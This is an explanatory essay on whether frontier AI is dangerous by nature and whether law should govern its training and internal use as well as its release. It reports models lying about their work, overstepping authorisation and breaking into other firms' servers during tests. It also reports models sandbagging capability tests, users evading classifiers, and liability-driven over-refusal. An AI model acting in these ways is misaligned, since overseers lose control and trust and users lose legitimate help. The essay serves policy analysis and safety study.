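# Is powerful AI dangerous by its nature, and should rules therefore cover its development as well as its deployment?

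## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

The debate over rules for powerful AI is mainly about whether the law should apply while a company is still building a model or only once people outside the company can use it. This dispute stems from a disagreement about what makes such systems dangerous. Some people think a sufficiently capable system is unsafe almost by definition, because power can do damage even when nobody means harm. Others think safety depends on how people build, deploy and use a system. The debate mostly concerns *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

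OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, planned to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the company dropped the plan after internal tests. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI found that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done. The problem came partly from an intended improvement. OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle, and in tests it sometimes tried to use a tool or service without permission (Origo, *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki*, 2026).

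No customer ever used GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's own tests caught the fault, so on one view a public authority had no role yet. On the opposite view, there was already something to regulate, because a very capable model was running on the company's machines with access to tools, and OpenAI remained free, as Origo notes, to train later models from the same base.

### How training produces abilities nobody listed

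A programmer spells out what ordinary software will do, but the developer of an AI model writes a training procedure, and the model's abilities come out of that. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, explains how training produces these abilities. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, a number called a *weight*. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold patterns that no one put there by hand. In an image model, for example, early layers may come to detect edges, which deeper layers combine into faces.

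Developers train frontier models in two main steps. *Pre-training* takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. *Post-training* then refines the base model with hand-picked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct.

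Developers don't specify a list of skills in either step, so they learn much of what a model can do by testing it afterwards. Bengio and colleagues define *emergent capabilities* as ones that are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up. The abilities are also general, so a model that writes working software can help to write malware. Developers can influence this by removing dangerous material from the training data, but they cannot choose abilities one at a time. Both camps argue from this generality. One concludes that the hazard begins with training, and the other that a model has no particular purpose, good or bad, until somebody gives it one.

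### Capability, propensity and safeguards

People who ask whether a model is dangerous may be asking about its capabilities, its propensities or its safeguards. A *capability* is something a model can do when someone, or the model itself, tries to get it done. A *propensity* is something a model tends to do when left to act. A *safeguard* is a measure that keeps a capability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its activity or restricting who has access. The three can change in different directions, as they did in OpenAI's models of 2026.

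OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for grading dangerous abilities. The announcement came two days before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. At the Critical level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI had never before put a model in this class, and the finding obliged it to apply stronger safeguards.

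The same model did better than a weaker one on propensity. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the target they were authorized to attack. It devised the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, and 0% for Astra. OpenAI was testing its own new product, and the test covers only one kind of situation in which a model might overstep. Origo reports that Astra did act outside its assigned task in certain situations during simulated cyber tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The 0% result therefore holds for the situations OpenAI tried and does not establish a fixed trait of the model.

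Safeguards also vary separately from capability. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is better at cyberattacks than GPT-6 Astra. In an internal test using recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, it ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that it is less useful for permitted security work, because OpenAI tightened the restrictions on riskier requests. The capability is still in the model's weights, so anyone who gets round the restrictions can use it. In early tests, GPT-6.2 resisted efforts to get round them less well than its predecessor, and OpenAI adjusted its refusals in response.

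The documents the company publishes with each model follow roughly the same division. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers obedience to restrictions and honesty towards users in a chapter on alignment, and dangerous abilities in a later chapter. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for capabilities, safeguards and internal deployment.

Capability and propensity are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In such a case, a propensity hides a capability, and the tester underestimates what the model can do.

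### The life of a model, and who controls it

During **training**, the developer decides what data to use, how large to make the model and what behaviour to reward. Some developers own their chips and others rent them, so data centre owners may also have some influence over training. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations do it.

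**Testing.** Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so testing is more a part of development than a final check. They run most of the tests and choose which outsiders take part. For GPT-6 Astra, the outsiders included the UK institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

**Internal use** is a company's use of a model for its own tasks, including research into the next model. It can begin before any customer sees the model. The developer has sole control over this use, and outsiders know little about it. Infobae reports that before OpenAI widened its internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, it evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and set up a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, quotes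 OpenAI as calling Astra its first "externally released" model to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. This wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached the threshold earlier.

In a **release**, the developer makes the model available to outsiders and decides who gets it and on what terms. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. Users usually receive a *system*, which combines the model with an interface, filters and links to other software.

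**Use by others.** At this stage, the developer shares control with the firms that use its model. A firm that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model chooses its instructions, the data it receives and the actions it may take. If the developer still runs the model on its own servers, it can monitor the traffic, change the safeguards or cut the customer off. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a model's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control of it: how critical the connected systems are, what the model has access to, and what it has permission to do. The firm that installs the model often determines all three.

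**Copying of the weights.** The weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called an *open-weight model*. The developer can then no longer recall it or watch how people use it, and others can remove its safeguards more easily. Weights can also be stolen, even before release, because the file exists as soon as training produces it. A cheaper way to copy part of a model's capability, without stealing the weights, is *distillation*, in which someone trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one.

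In most public debate, "deployment" means release, but Bengio and colleagues also include a developer's own use of a model. A law on "deployment" could therefore cover GPT-6.1 Astra or miss it, depending on which meaning the drafters intended. The terms *internal use* and *release* avoid this ambiguity.

### Two routes to harm and four places for a rule

*Misuse* is harm caused by a person who uses a model for a harmful end, such as writing scam messages or breaking into a network. *Misdirection* is harm caused when a system pursues an end nobody intended, because its goal was badly stated or its training was faulty. Bengio and colleagues give an example of faulty training in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate well, but it had learned the wrong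 goal.

Misuse requires a capable model and a person with bad intentions, so a developer can work against it by limiting what the model will do and for whom. Misdirection requires no such person and can begin while the developer's own staff are running the model. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over faults of this kind. Some harms fit neither category. A model that invents a legal citation has made an error, and Bengio and colleagues treat effects on employment as a separate class of risk.

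Lawmakers can attach duties at different points, and the cancelled model shows how far each choice would reach.

| Target of the rule | What sets off the duty | Who has to comply | Reach over GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Training a model of a certain kind, for instance above a set amount of computation | The developer | From the training run onwards |
| Release | Making a model available outside the company | The developer | None, since no release took place |
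| Use | Putting a model to a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis | Whoever builds or runs the application | None, unless the rule counts OpenAI's own use |
| The company as a whole | Being a developer of a certain size or type | The developer, for all its models and practices | Throughout |

The rows partly overlap. A rule that takes effect at release may require tests that the developer has to run months earlier, and such a rule also affects development, even if it doesn't mention it.

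### Where the dispute came from

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out an early version of the worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He disputed the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Machines that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Since machines also act faster than people can follow, he argued, their owners may not know in time when to switch them off. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped it. If nobody can interrupt a machine, he wrote, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A designer can attend to much of this, for example by stating the goal well and providing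 a way to intervene. But Wiener also compared the machine to a slave, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", which is close to saying that the danger grows with the capability itself.

The British statistician I. J. Good added the idea that made development look like the decisive stage. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People now call this process *recursive self-improvement*. Good supported building the machine, and wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depends on building it early. He added the condition that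 it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

For decades none of this had much bearing on legislation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how British policy came to rely on existing regulators and, in a 2022 paper, adopted the principle that government should "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". ChatGPT appeared late that year, and in 2023 opinion split. *The Danger of Runaway AI* (Davidson, 2023) called the risk "inherent to the technology itself" and proposed a government licence for the few companies that develop frontier models. A longer policy paper on frontier regulation from the same year took a similar position. The computer scientist Andrew Ng and others wanted rules on applications but not on the underlying technology. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute to monitor the risks and hosted an international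 summit, but it left frontier development unregulated. The government that took office in 2024 promised to regulate it but had not yet done so when *From Turing to Tomorrow* was written.

In 2026 some developers brought the argument back to the training stage. After security incidents in which test versions of their models reached other companies' platforms, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both said it would make sense to "pace" development, Bloomberg reports. OpenAI briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access.

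## Deciding which claim about danger is being made

People who call powerful AI dangerous by its nature can mean three different things. The *hazard reading* is that anything capable of great good can also do great harm if misdirected. The *default reading* is that harm is likely unless a specific effort to prevent it succeeds. The *necessity reading* is that nothing anyone can do will make the system acceptably safe. People often switch between these claims, though evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

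### What would make each reading true

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives an example of the hazard reading in its model bill for American state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill's findings begin with the claim that frontier AI, "when it goes wrong at scale, can cause death, serious injury, or catastrophic disruption". This is true if there is any realistic route from a model's abilities to such harm. The next finding, that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

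The hazard reading is almost trivially true of general-purpose models, because their abilities can serve good or bad ends. It doesn't apply to some useful things, but these tend to be narrow. A program that predicts rain, for example, helps farmers a good deal but would be of little use to a criminal. The hazard reading also leaves out how likely harm is, so it applies to a dam and a kitchen knife alike.

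The default reading makes a claim about probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defend a strong version of it. On the book's website, *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* discusses plans to give a very capable AI only harmless-looking jobs, such as persuading politicians to ban dangerous AI. It objects that an AI able to help would be "so capable that it would already need to be aligned", meaning that developers would already need to have made it pursue the goals people intend. The default reading is true if systems that capable usually cause serious harm when nobody has worked out how to align them, but not if ordinary training usually produces systems that do roughly what people want or whose failures stay small.

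Someone can accept the default reading and still be optimistic, provided the effort needed for safety is feasible and people make it. An aeroplane that nobody maintains will eventually crash, yet flying is very safe. The American law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, was less hopeful about the present: "We simply do not know how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe." Weil was describing what people knew in 2024, and new research could make his statement false.

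On the necessity reading, research would not help. Some computer scientists argue that people could never control a system much more capable than themselves. In the debate over liability, Keith Porcaro comes near this position in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), where he writes that advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that "cannot be fully mitigated". Taken literally, his claim is weaker, because the remaining risk might be small enough to accept. A one-page summary of the model bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026) uses the stronger phrase "a high degree of risk, even with safeguards in place", but this refers to the safeguards companies use now and leaves open whether better ones could lower the risk.

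If a developer showed that even one sufficiently powerful system was acceptably safe, that would refute the claim that powerful AI is necessarily dangerous. Defenders of the claim can answer that today's models are not yet powerful enough to count, so a good safety record so far is weak evidence either way.

### Hazard, risk and the word "safe"

Safety engineers have long distinguished hazard from risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is guidance from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards. It defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, and *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

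Britain's product safety office uses the same definition of hazard, and OPSS (2021) also cites European Union guidelines that call a hazard an "intrinsic property of the product". In these terms, every hazard is part of a thing's nature, but risk also depends on the surroundings.

Suppose two organisations run identical copies of a model that can write attack software good enough to shut down a hospital's network. One keeps its copy on a machine with no outside connection, and a few vetted employees use it. The other connects its copy to the internet and lets anyone use it. All the figures below are invented, and each chance assumes that the step above it has happened.

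| | Closed system | Open system |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from a successful attack | €10 million | €10 million |
| Chance in a year that someone attempts an attack with it | 1 in 100 | 9 in 10 |
| Chance that the attack gets into the hospital's network | 1 in 50 | 1 in 3 |
| Chance that nobody stops it in time | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of harm in a year | 1 in 50,000 | 3 in 20 |
| Expected loss in a year | €200 | €1.5 million |

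The risk differs by a factor of 7,500 even though the hazard is the same. People who think safety depends on how a system is built, placed and used have this kind of difference in mind.

The figures for the closed system, however, assume that the model stays where its owners put it. Unlike a drum of solvent, a capable model may be able to change who or what is exposed to it. OpenAI's agents did so in the July 2026 break-ins. Porcaro counts at least four breaches and says that OpenAI took nearly a week to learn that it was responsible for the one at Hugging Face. With such systems, the probability of harm depends partly on capability, so the case for calling power itself dangerous is stronger than the bare hazard reading suggests. But Porcaro notes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about what a well-isolated system would do.

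The word "safe" needs similar care. ISO/IEC define *safety* as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and *tolerable risk* as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. They assume that every product leaves some residual risk, so "AI can never be completely safe" is true, as it is of any other product, such as a ladder. People who disagree about whether AI can be *acceptably* safe need to state what level of risk they would accept, and many never do. Their guide advises writers to avoid describing things as "safe" where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers may take the word as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

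### Removing a hazard instead of guarding it

From the 1970s the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued that chemical plants relied too heavily on equipment to contain dangerous substances. Because equipment such as a valve can fail, he preferred to remove or reduce the danger itself where possible, for instance by replacing a flammable solvent with a harmless one or by keeping much less of a toxic chemical on site. Engineers call this approach *inherently safer design*.

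ISO/IEC recommend the same order, in which designers should first change the product itself, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users. Protection that comes from the product's own design tends to keep working, whereas "even well-designed guards and protective devices can fail or be violated" and people may ignore instructions.

Most AI safeguards are guards in this sense, since they leave the dangerous ability in the model's weights, as OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6.2 Astra did. A company's usage policy is closer to the leaflet in the box. To remove the hazard, a developer would have to build a model that lacks the ability, perhaps by leaving material out of the training data, training for one narrow task, or building a system that cannot act on its own. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal for strict limits on advanced AI, would reward developers for this restraint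 by placing no requirements on systems in its lightest tier, which are weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence.

The dangerous ability and the useful one are often the same. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to an AI trained to drive red cars, which will also be able to drive blue ones. An AI that could persuade any politician would need a detailed understanding of people, and it could use that understanding for other ends. The book also considers an AI that only writes mathematical proofs for an automatic checker. Such a system might be weak enough to be "passively safe", but nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop someone else from building a dangerous AI.

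That test of usefulness is very demanding. A hospital that wants help reading scans doesn't need its software to prevent the creation of superintelligence, and a narrow model may serve it well. The argument is stronger for frontier models, which customers pay for largely because they are general. Removing the hazard by design therefore looks feasible for many applications but hardest for the models this dispute is about.

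In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil makes a more hopeful comparison with guns. He writes that nobody knows how to make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, while AI developers are working on ways to separate good uses from bad. But the measures he has in mind are safeguards against misuse, so in Kletz's terms they would mostly guard against the hazard without removing it.

### The legal test for abnormally dangerous activities

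American tort law, which decides when people must pay for injuries they cause, has a category for activities that stay dangerous despite precautions, called *abnormally dangerous activities*. Normally an injured person has to prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. But someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is under *strict liability*, meaning they have to pay however careful they were.

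The usual reference is section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of case law that courts often follow but that does not bind them. Lewis & Clark Law School's teaching materials, *Strict Liability*, reproduce the text, which sets two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage".

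The materials illustrate the test with a farmer who burns straw after the planting season. He takes every reasonable precaution, but such fires still spread to neighbouring land about 10 percent of the time and are then likely to cause substantial damage. If the wind picks up and his neighbour's property burns, she may get nothing under negligence law because he did nothing wrong, but under strict liability he pays. The rule does not forbid such activities, and companies blast rock with dynamite every day under strict liability.

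The test requires more than a hazard, because a significant risk must remain even when people take reasonable care. It requires less than the necessity reading, since people could do much more than take reasonable care. The common-usage condition has little to do with danger. Driving kills many people but falls outside the category because nearly everyone does it. So a court's refusal to put AI in the category would not by itself show that AI is safe.

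The Restatement's rule on wild animals is closer to the default reading. It applies to kinds of animal that people have not generally domesticated and that are "likely, unless restrained, to cause personal injury". A separate rule covers an individual animal whose owner knows, or should know, that it has dangerous tendencies unusual for its kind. Much of the argument over AI is about whether to judge a frontier model by its kind, as the law judges a tiger, or by what is known about that particular model, as the law judges a dog.

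### Weil's case for including frontier AI

Weil compares frontier development to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, and he argues that it can meet both conditions of section 20. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that it is plainly not in common usage, at least with current technology. He argues that risk remains even when developers take care, because alignment and safety are unsolved technical problems, so a company can follow the best existing practice and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid.

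He also thinks negligence law focuses on the wrong question. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but seldom whether the trip was worth the risk to others or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. Similarly, a court would probably examine how a company tested its model and ignore the decision to build a system that nobody fully understands.

Weil argues that the reasons behind the category fit AI. In an online reply to a critic, though, he quoted his own paper, in which he calls extending the category to AI a "substantial doctrinal innovation" and concedes that a mechanical application of existing doctrine probably would not produce that result. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he explains that courts could extend the category if the evidence of danger persuades them, or state legislatures could instruct them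 to.

Even under strict liability, a company will not pay in full for harm so large that it bankrupts the company or leaves no court to hear the case. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages to ordinary compensation in cases that look like near misses. He imagines an AI that runs a drug trial and deceives 100 people into taking part, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. Compensation comes to $10 million. If the court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive a further $20 million. Weil admits that the scheme depends on estimates nobody can yet make well, and that it works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

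### Objections to Weil's argument

Some of the objections concern legal categories. Porcaro supports strict liability for advanced AI but concedes that courts have traditionally applied it to injury and property damage. The breaches of July 2026 involved data. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) contrasts AI with dynamite, which is highly dangerous but does its damage within predictable limits. This contrast creates a difficulty for both sides, because unpredictable harm is harder to guard against, but section 20 requires a *foreseeable* risk.

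Others object to making the supplier pay for what a customer does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI with electricity. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but suing it over a customer's misuse of the current would make no sense. The comparison works fairly well for misuse, but less well for an agent that breaks into another company's servers during a test, because the fault then lies with the supplier and its equipment, as it does with the badly maintained line.

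Ketan Ramakrishnan gives the fullest critique in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he prefers negligence as the main basis for liability. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack into a crypto wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay for the theft, and Ramakrishnan thinks virtually all courts would reject that result. His deeper objection is that a company will hold back useful abilities if it must pay for every harm but can charge for only some of the benefits. For example, its model might refuse to discuss safe doses of a common medicine because a few users could misuse the answer.

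Weil answers that governments should reward such benefits directly, with subsidies or prizes, and should not let companies leave the costs of their risks to others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about medicine doses. Even a generously subsidised developer would save money by making the model refuse, so the subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which no legislature is likely to manage. Ramakrishnan's argument seems stronger for everyday uses. It is less clear that it is stronger for the catastrophic risks that concern Weil most, where extra caution from developers may be worth some lost benefits.

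A narrower rule would avoid many of these problems by applying strict liability only to harm from abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan still sees two legal obstacles. American courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous items rather than use them, with gun sales the standard example. He also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to more developers, which could put the activity in common usage, so that AI no longer counted as abnormally dangerous even if it were no safer. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this problem by emphasising instead that the activity is concentrated in a few companies that profit from it.

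Ramakrishnan accepts that serious risks can arise while frontier AI is being developed and used internally, and he calls for regulation that applies before any harm occurs. He and Weil disagree more about which legal tool to use than about the danger.

### Manheim's argument about what "safe" can mean

The policy researcher David Manheim asks instead what would justify calling a model safe. In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, he describes how engineers check a metal rod. They rate it for a certain load, at certain temperatures, for a certain time, and it fails if it does not hold up within those limits. The check makes sense because the engineers know what would count as failure.

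Manheim argues that nobody has specified what language models must never do or where people must not use them. Testers can look for known faults, but they have no standard that the model as a whole could pass or fail. Calling a model safe is meaningless if nothing would count as it being unsafe. He concludes that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without stating what people can safely use it for, checking it against a relevant standard and warning them against other uses.

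That last step goes too far, as several readers told him. A rod that is strong enough for a car stays strong enough if someone tears up the standard. Another reader pointed out that people can discuss when a grizzly bear is safe even though there is no official standard for bears. The lack of a standard reflects the limits of our knowledge and may have no bearing on whether the rod is strong. Even without a standard, if skilled testers try hard to make a model do something dangerous and fail, that is some evidence that the danger is less likely.

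Manheim accepted the distinction between what is true and what people know, and he suggested a clumsier title about what anyone can reasonably *claim*. That version of the argument is sound and applies to both sides. A company that calls its model safe should say which failures it looked for, and a critic who calls the model unsafe by nature should say what the failure would be, though a rough description is often enough. As one reader remarked, people don't need a specification to agree that something that kills 99 percent of life on Earth is unsafe.

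Another reader went further and claimed that only the applications of models can be unsafe, not the models themselves. He made an exception for what he called exotic concerns about models with goals of their own, which are the concerns Yudkowsky and Soares raise.

### Questions to ask of a claim that AI is inherently dangerous

When Davidson says the risk is "inherent to the technology itself," he means something milder than the necessity reading his words suggest, as a few questions show.

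- Which systems does the claim cover? Davidson means AI that surpasses humans in fields such as persuasion and hacking and pursues goals autonomously. Most of what companies now sell as AI falls outside that description.
- What is the harm, and how would it come about? He describes developers who give a system unintended goals by accident and then lose control of it. Evidence about criminals who misuse chatbots would not support this.
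- Is the harm possible, likely or unavoidable? Davidson writes that developers "could" pose massive risks. He mentions a period of five to twenty years, but a date is not a probability.
- How much care does the claim assume, and from whom? He wants safety standards and an authority to enforce them. That would make little sense if he thought no effort could succeed.
- What does "inherent" rule out? In Davidson's case, it rules out the idea that the danger comes from one particular use of the system. It does not rule out a technical remedy.
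- How much risk would the speaker accept, and what evidence would change their mind? Davidson warns that the danger could emerge very suddenly, so years without an accident would not reassure him much. He would need to say which test results would.

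## Judging the argument from misuse

The simplest argument that powerful AI is dangerous by its nature doesn't involve machines with goals of their own. It has four steps:

1. A general ability serves good and bad ends alike.
2. Some people have bad ends.
3. Safeguards are imperfect, so some of those people will get help from a model.
4. Therefore, the more capable models become, the more harm people will do with them.

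Few people on either side reject the first three. On the first, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* cites recent misuse of the company's Claude models as a sign that AI's progress in coding and data analysis carries over to weapons and intelligence work.

The conclusion doesn't follow from those three steps alone. Good maps help burglars as well as postmen, and nobody can stop burglars from reading them, but better maps may not lead to more burglary if finding the house was never the hard part. The argument also requires the premise that the model gives wrongdoers something they lacked, and that this gain is greater than whatever safeguards and defenders take away. Because that premise depends on the size of each effect, it may be true of some kinds of harm and false of others.

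The argument also concerns people who have access to a model. It therefore applies mostly from release onwards, except in cases of insider misuse or theft of the weights.

### What a model cannot tell from a request

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that people will misuse AI but deny that developers can prevent most of it by changing the model. They argued this in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center highlighted the essay in March 2024, well before AI agents could do much hacking by themselves.

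Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to get someone to open a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to particular people. But such an email may contain only a reminder of a deadline and a request to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the criminal doesn't have to show the model. A marketing department could send much the same words, so the only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write any emails.

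Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology, where most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about bioengineering in general. Disinformation is similar, because a model that never produced a false sentence could still summarise real news stories for someone who then adds misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

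People more often complain that users can trick a model into dropping its refusals, which is known as *jailbreaking*. Developers may eventually fix that, but the phishing problem would remain because the model lacks the information it needs to decide correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. They also see a use for monitoring by whoever runs the model, since an investigator can look at hundreds of queries from one account instead of judging each one alone.

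Their claim is mainly about misuse, and they think it holds less strongly for accidents and other failures. They agree that it makes sense to study the model when it gives wrong answers about an election. They also accept that some material, such as child sexual abuse images, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that developers should train models to refuse requests for it.

At first they put intimate images made without consent in the same group. They withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person pictured consented. But they still think a developer may reasonably block all nude images, because innocent users would lose much less than they would from a ban on emails. This is a significant concession, because it means that a model that cannot tell good requests from bad ones can still refuse both, and whether it should depends on what innocent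 users would lose.

### O'Keefe's reply

In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that the essay made important points but went too far. He thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Finding the right place takes skill, and he considers blanket statements excluding either option unhelpful.

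Part of the disagreement is about the word "property". For O'Keefe, safety is a property of the model whenever changing the model is a sensible way to reduce harm. Narayanan and Kapoor mean that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes sense only in a specified context. Both claims can be true. Their practical disagreement is about how often the exceptions come up, and settling it requires looking at specific cases.

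Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biology cases that support each side of the argument. In one, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous content) block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. The company judged that these gave mostly clerical help. In another case, a customer had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application about how a family of viruses evades the immune system. This took about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

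Anthropic does not claim that either scientist meant harm. It is also assessing its own safeguards, and it can only report the cases it noticed. Still, the bird flu case supports O'Keefe, because a filter on requests to the model and its answers made a real difference to how much help the user got. The grant application resembles the phishing email, since the same knowledge can help people who want to weaken a virus and people who want to strengthen it.

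### Working out the marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. Narayanan and Kapoor were part of a group that proposed a way to assess this for open-weight models. Using this method, the group judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for intimate images made without consent.

Suppose people attempt some serious crime 1,000 times a year, and 0.1% of the attempts succeed. A new model triples the success rate, and its developer adds safeguards that stop 90% of the extra successes.

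| Situation (all figures invented) | Attempts | Success rate before safeguards | Harmful successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Model without safeguards | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| Model, safeguards stop 90% of added successes | 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.2 |
| Model, safeguards stop 50% of added successes | 1,000 | 0.3% | 2 |
| Model also attracts 1,000 more attempts, safeguards stop 90% of added successes | 2,000 | 0.3% | 1.5 |

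The model adds two successes in the second row, and the safeguards in the third row reduce those to 0.2, a tenth as many. In general, if people make *N* attempts a year with a success rate of *p*, the model multiplies that rate by *r*, and safeguards stop a share *s* of the added successes, the total number of successes a year is *N* × *p* × [1 + (*r* − 1) × (1 − *s*)]. The last row needs a separate calculation because the number of attempts also changes.

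With these figures, it would be fair to call the model dangerous, because it triples the harm when nobody guards it, or nearly safe, because it adds only 0.2 of a success in practice. But the inputs are invented, and using them makes it easy to overlook how little anyone knows about the real ones.

Nobody has a full count of how often people try to misuse AI. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that figure covers only the users one company caught. Bengio and colleagues report that the harms from AI use in scams, blackmail and similar crimes are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited.

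Police and banks can at least estimate how often fraud succeeds without the model's help. For engineered pandemics, there have been too few attempts to calculate a success rate, and a guess that is off by a factor of ten changes the risk estimate by the same factor.

Measuring the multiplier takes an experiment that compares people who have the model with similar people who don't. A model's score on a written test is a poor substitute.

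**The share that safeguards stop.** A developer can count the requests it blocks but not the harmful ones it misses. Blocking 90% of harmful requests also doesn't mean stopping 90% of the people who make them, because people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, 65% of people who tried ten times would get through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the account before the tenth, but the share of people stopped can still be far from the share of requests blocked.

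The total also leaves out severity. An extra 0.2 successes a year matters little if each is a stolen password, but if each killed a million people, it would mean 200,000 more expected deaths a year.

### A randomised trial with laboratory novices

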